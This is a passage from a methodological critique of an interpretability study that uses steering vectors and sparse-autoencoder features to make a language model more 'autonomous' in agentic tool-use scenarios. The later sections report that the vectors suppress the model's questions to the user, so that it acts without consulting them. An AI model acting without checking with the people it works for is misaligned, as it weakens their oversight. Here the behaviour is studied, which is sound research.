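The match shows that rarely active features could account for the apparent concentration, though it does not prove that the pool had 700 features. Compared with ordinary activations, the vectors are spread out. The SAE represents an ordinary activation at this layer with at most 64 features, while the autonomy vector needs 147 features to account for 80% of the sum of its squared weights.

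A suitable null would repeat the construction with shuffled labels. The experimenter would randomly swap the two prompts in each pair, train a new probe, and count the features that hold half of its squared weights. Because the prompts are the same, this null has the same pool of active features. It also accounts for the vector being a weighted sum of features, which means that any probe trained this way would give a few features large weights.

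The list of feature weights that produces a given vector isn't unique. With 16,384 feature directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the weights can change in 14,336 independent ways without changing the vector, and some of these alternatives would spread it over nearly every feature. In the residual stream, a sum of several hundred dense directions should have roughly Gaussian coordinates, which would give an effective number of coordinates of about 680 out of 2,048. The same vector could therefore count as highly concentrated when measured over features and ordinary when measured over residual-stream coordinates, with no difference in how it affects the model.

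### Different vectors, similar behaviour

Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios in which the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but most pairs came from different layers, which makes them hard to compare. The vectors for tool use and risk-taking came from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065.

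All five nevertheless made the model more autonomous by Yap's measure, which counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything. A model that stops using tools also meets this definition, so the autonomy vector would score as perfectly autonomous at strength 5, where it eliminated every tool call. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on the measure at strength 2, and they mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

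Breakdown can't explain all of the overlap. At strength 2, the average number of actions other than questions rose from 0.30 per scenario to 2.10 with the autonomy vector, 1.48 with the tool-use vector and 1.22 with the deference vector. The types of action differed somewhat, with the autonomy vector producing about as many code runs as web searches and the tool-use vector, at its best strength, producing almost only web searches.

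Oddly, adding a vector for deference made the model defer less. Yap interprets the overlap as a single underlying tendency to act instead of asking. The overlap could also occur if asking for help is easily disrupted by many different vectors. A comparison with random vectors that have the same effect on unrelated text would help to distinguish these explanations, but Yap compared the vectors only with the unsteered model and with each other.

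If the vectors share a mechanism, they may change the activations of many of the same neurons in later layers despite pointing in different directions. An experimenter could test this by running the model on fixed text with each vector, ranking the neurons by activation change, and comparing the top of each list with those for random vectors. The measurement should include the prompt tokens, because when Yap added the autonomy vector only during generation, it had no significant effect, even at a strength that worked well when applied to every token.
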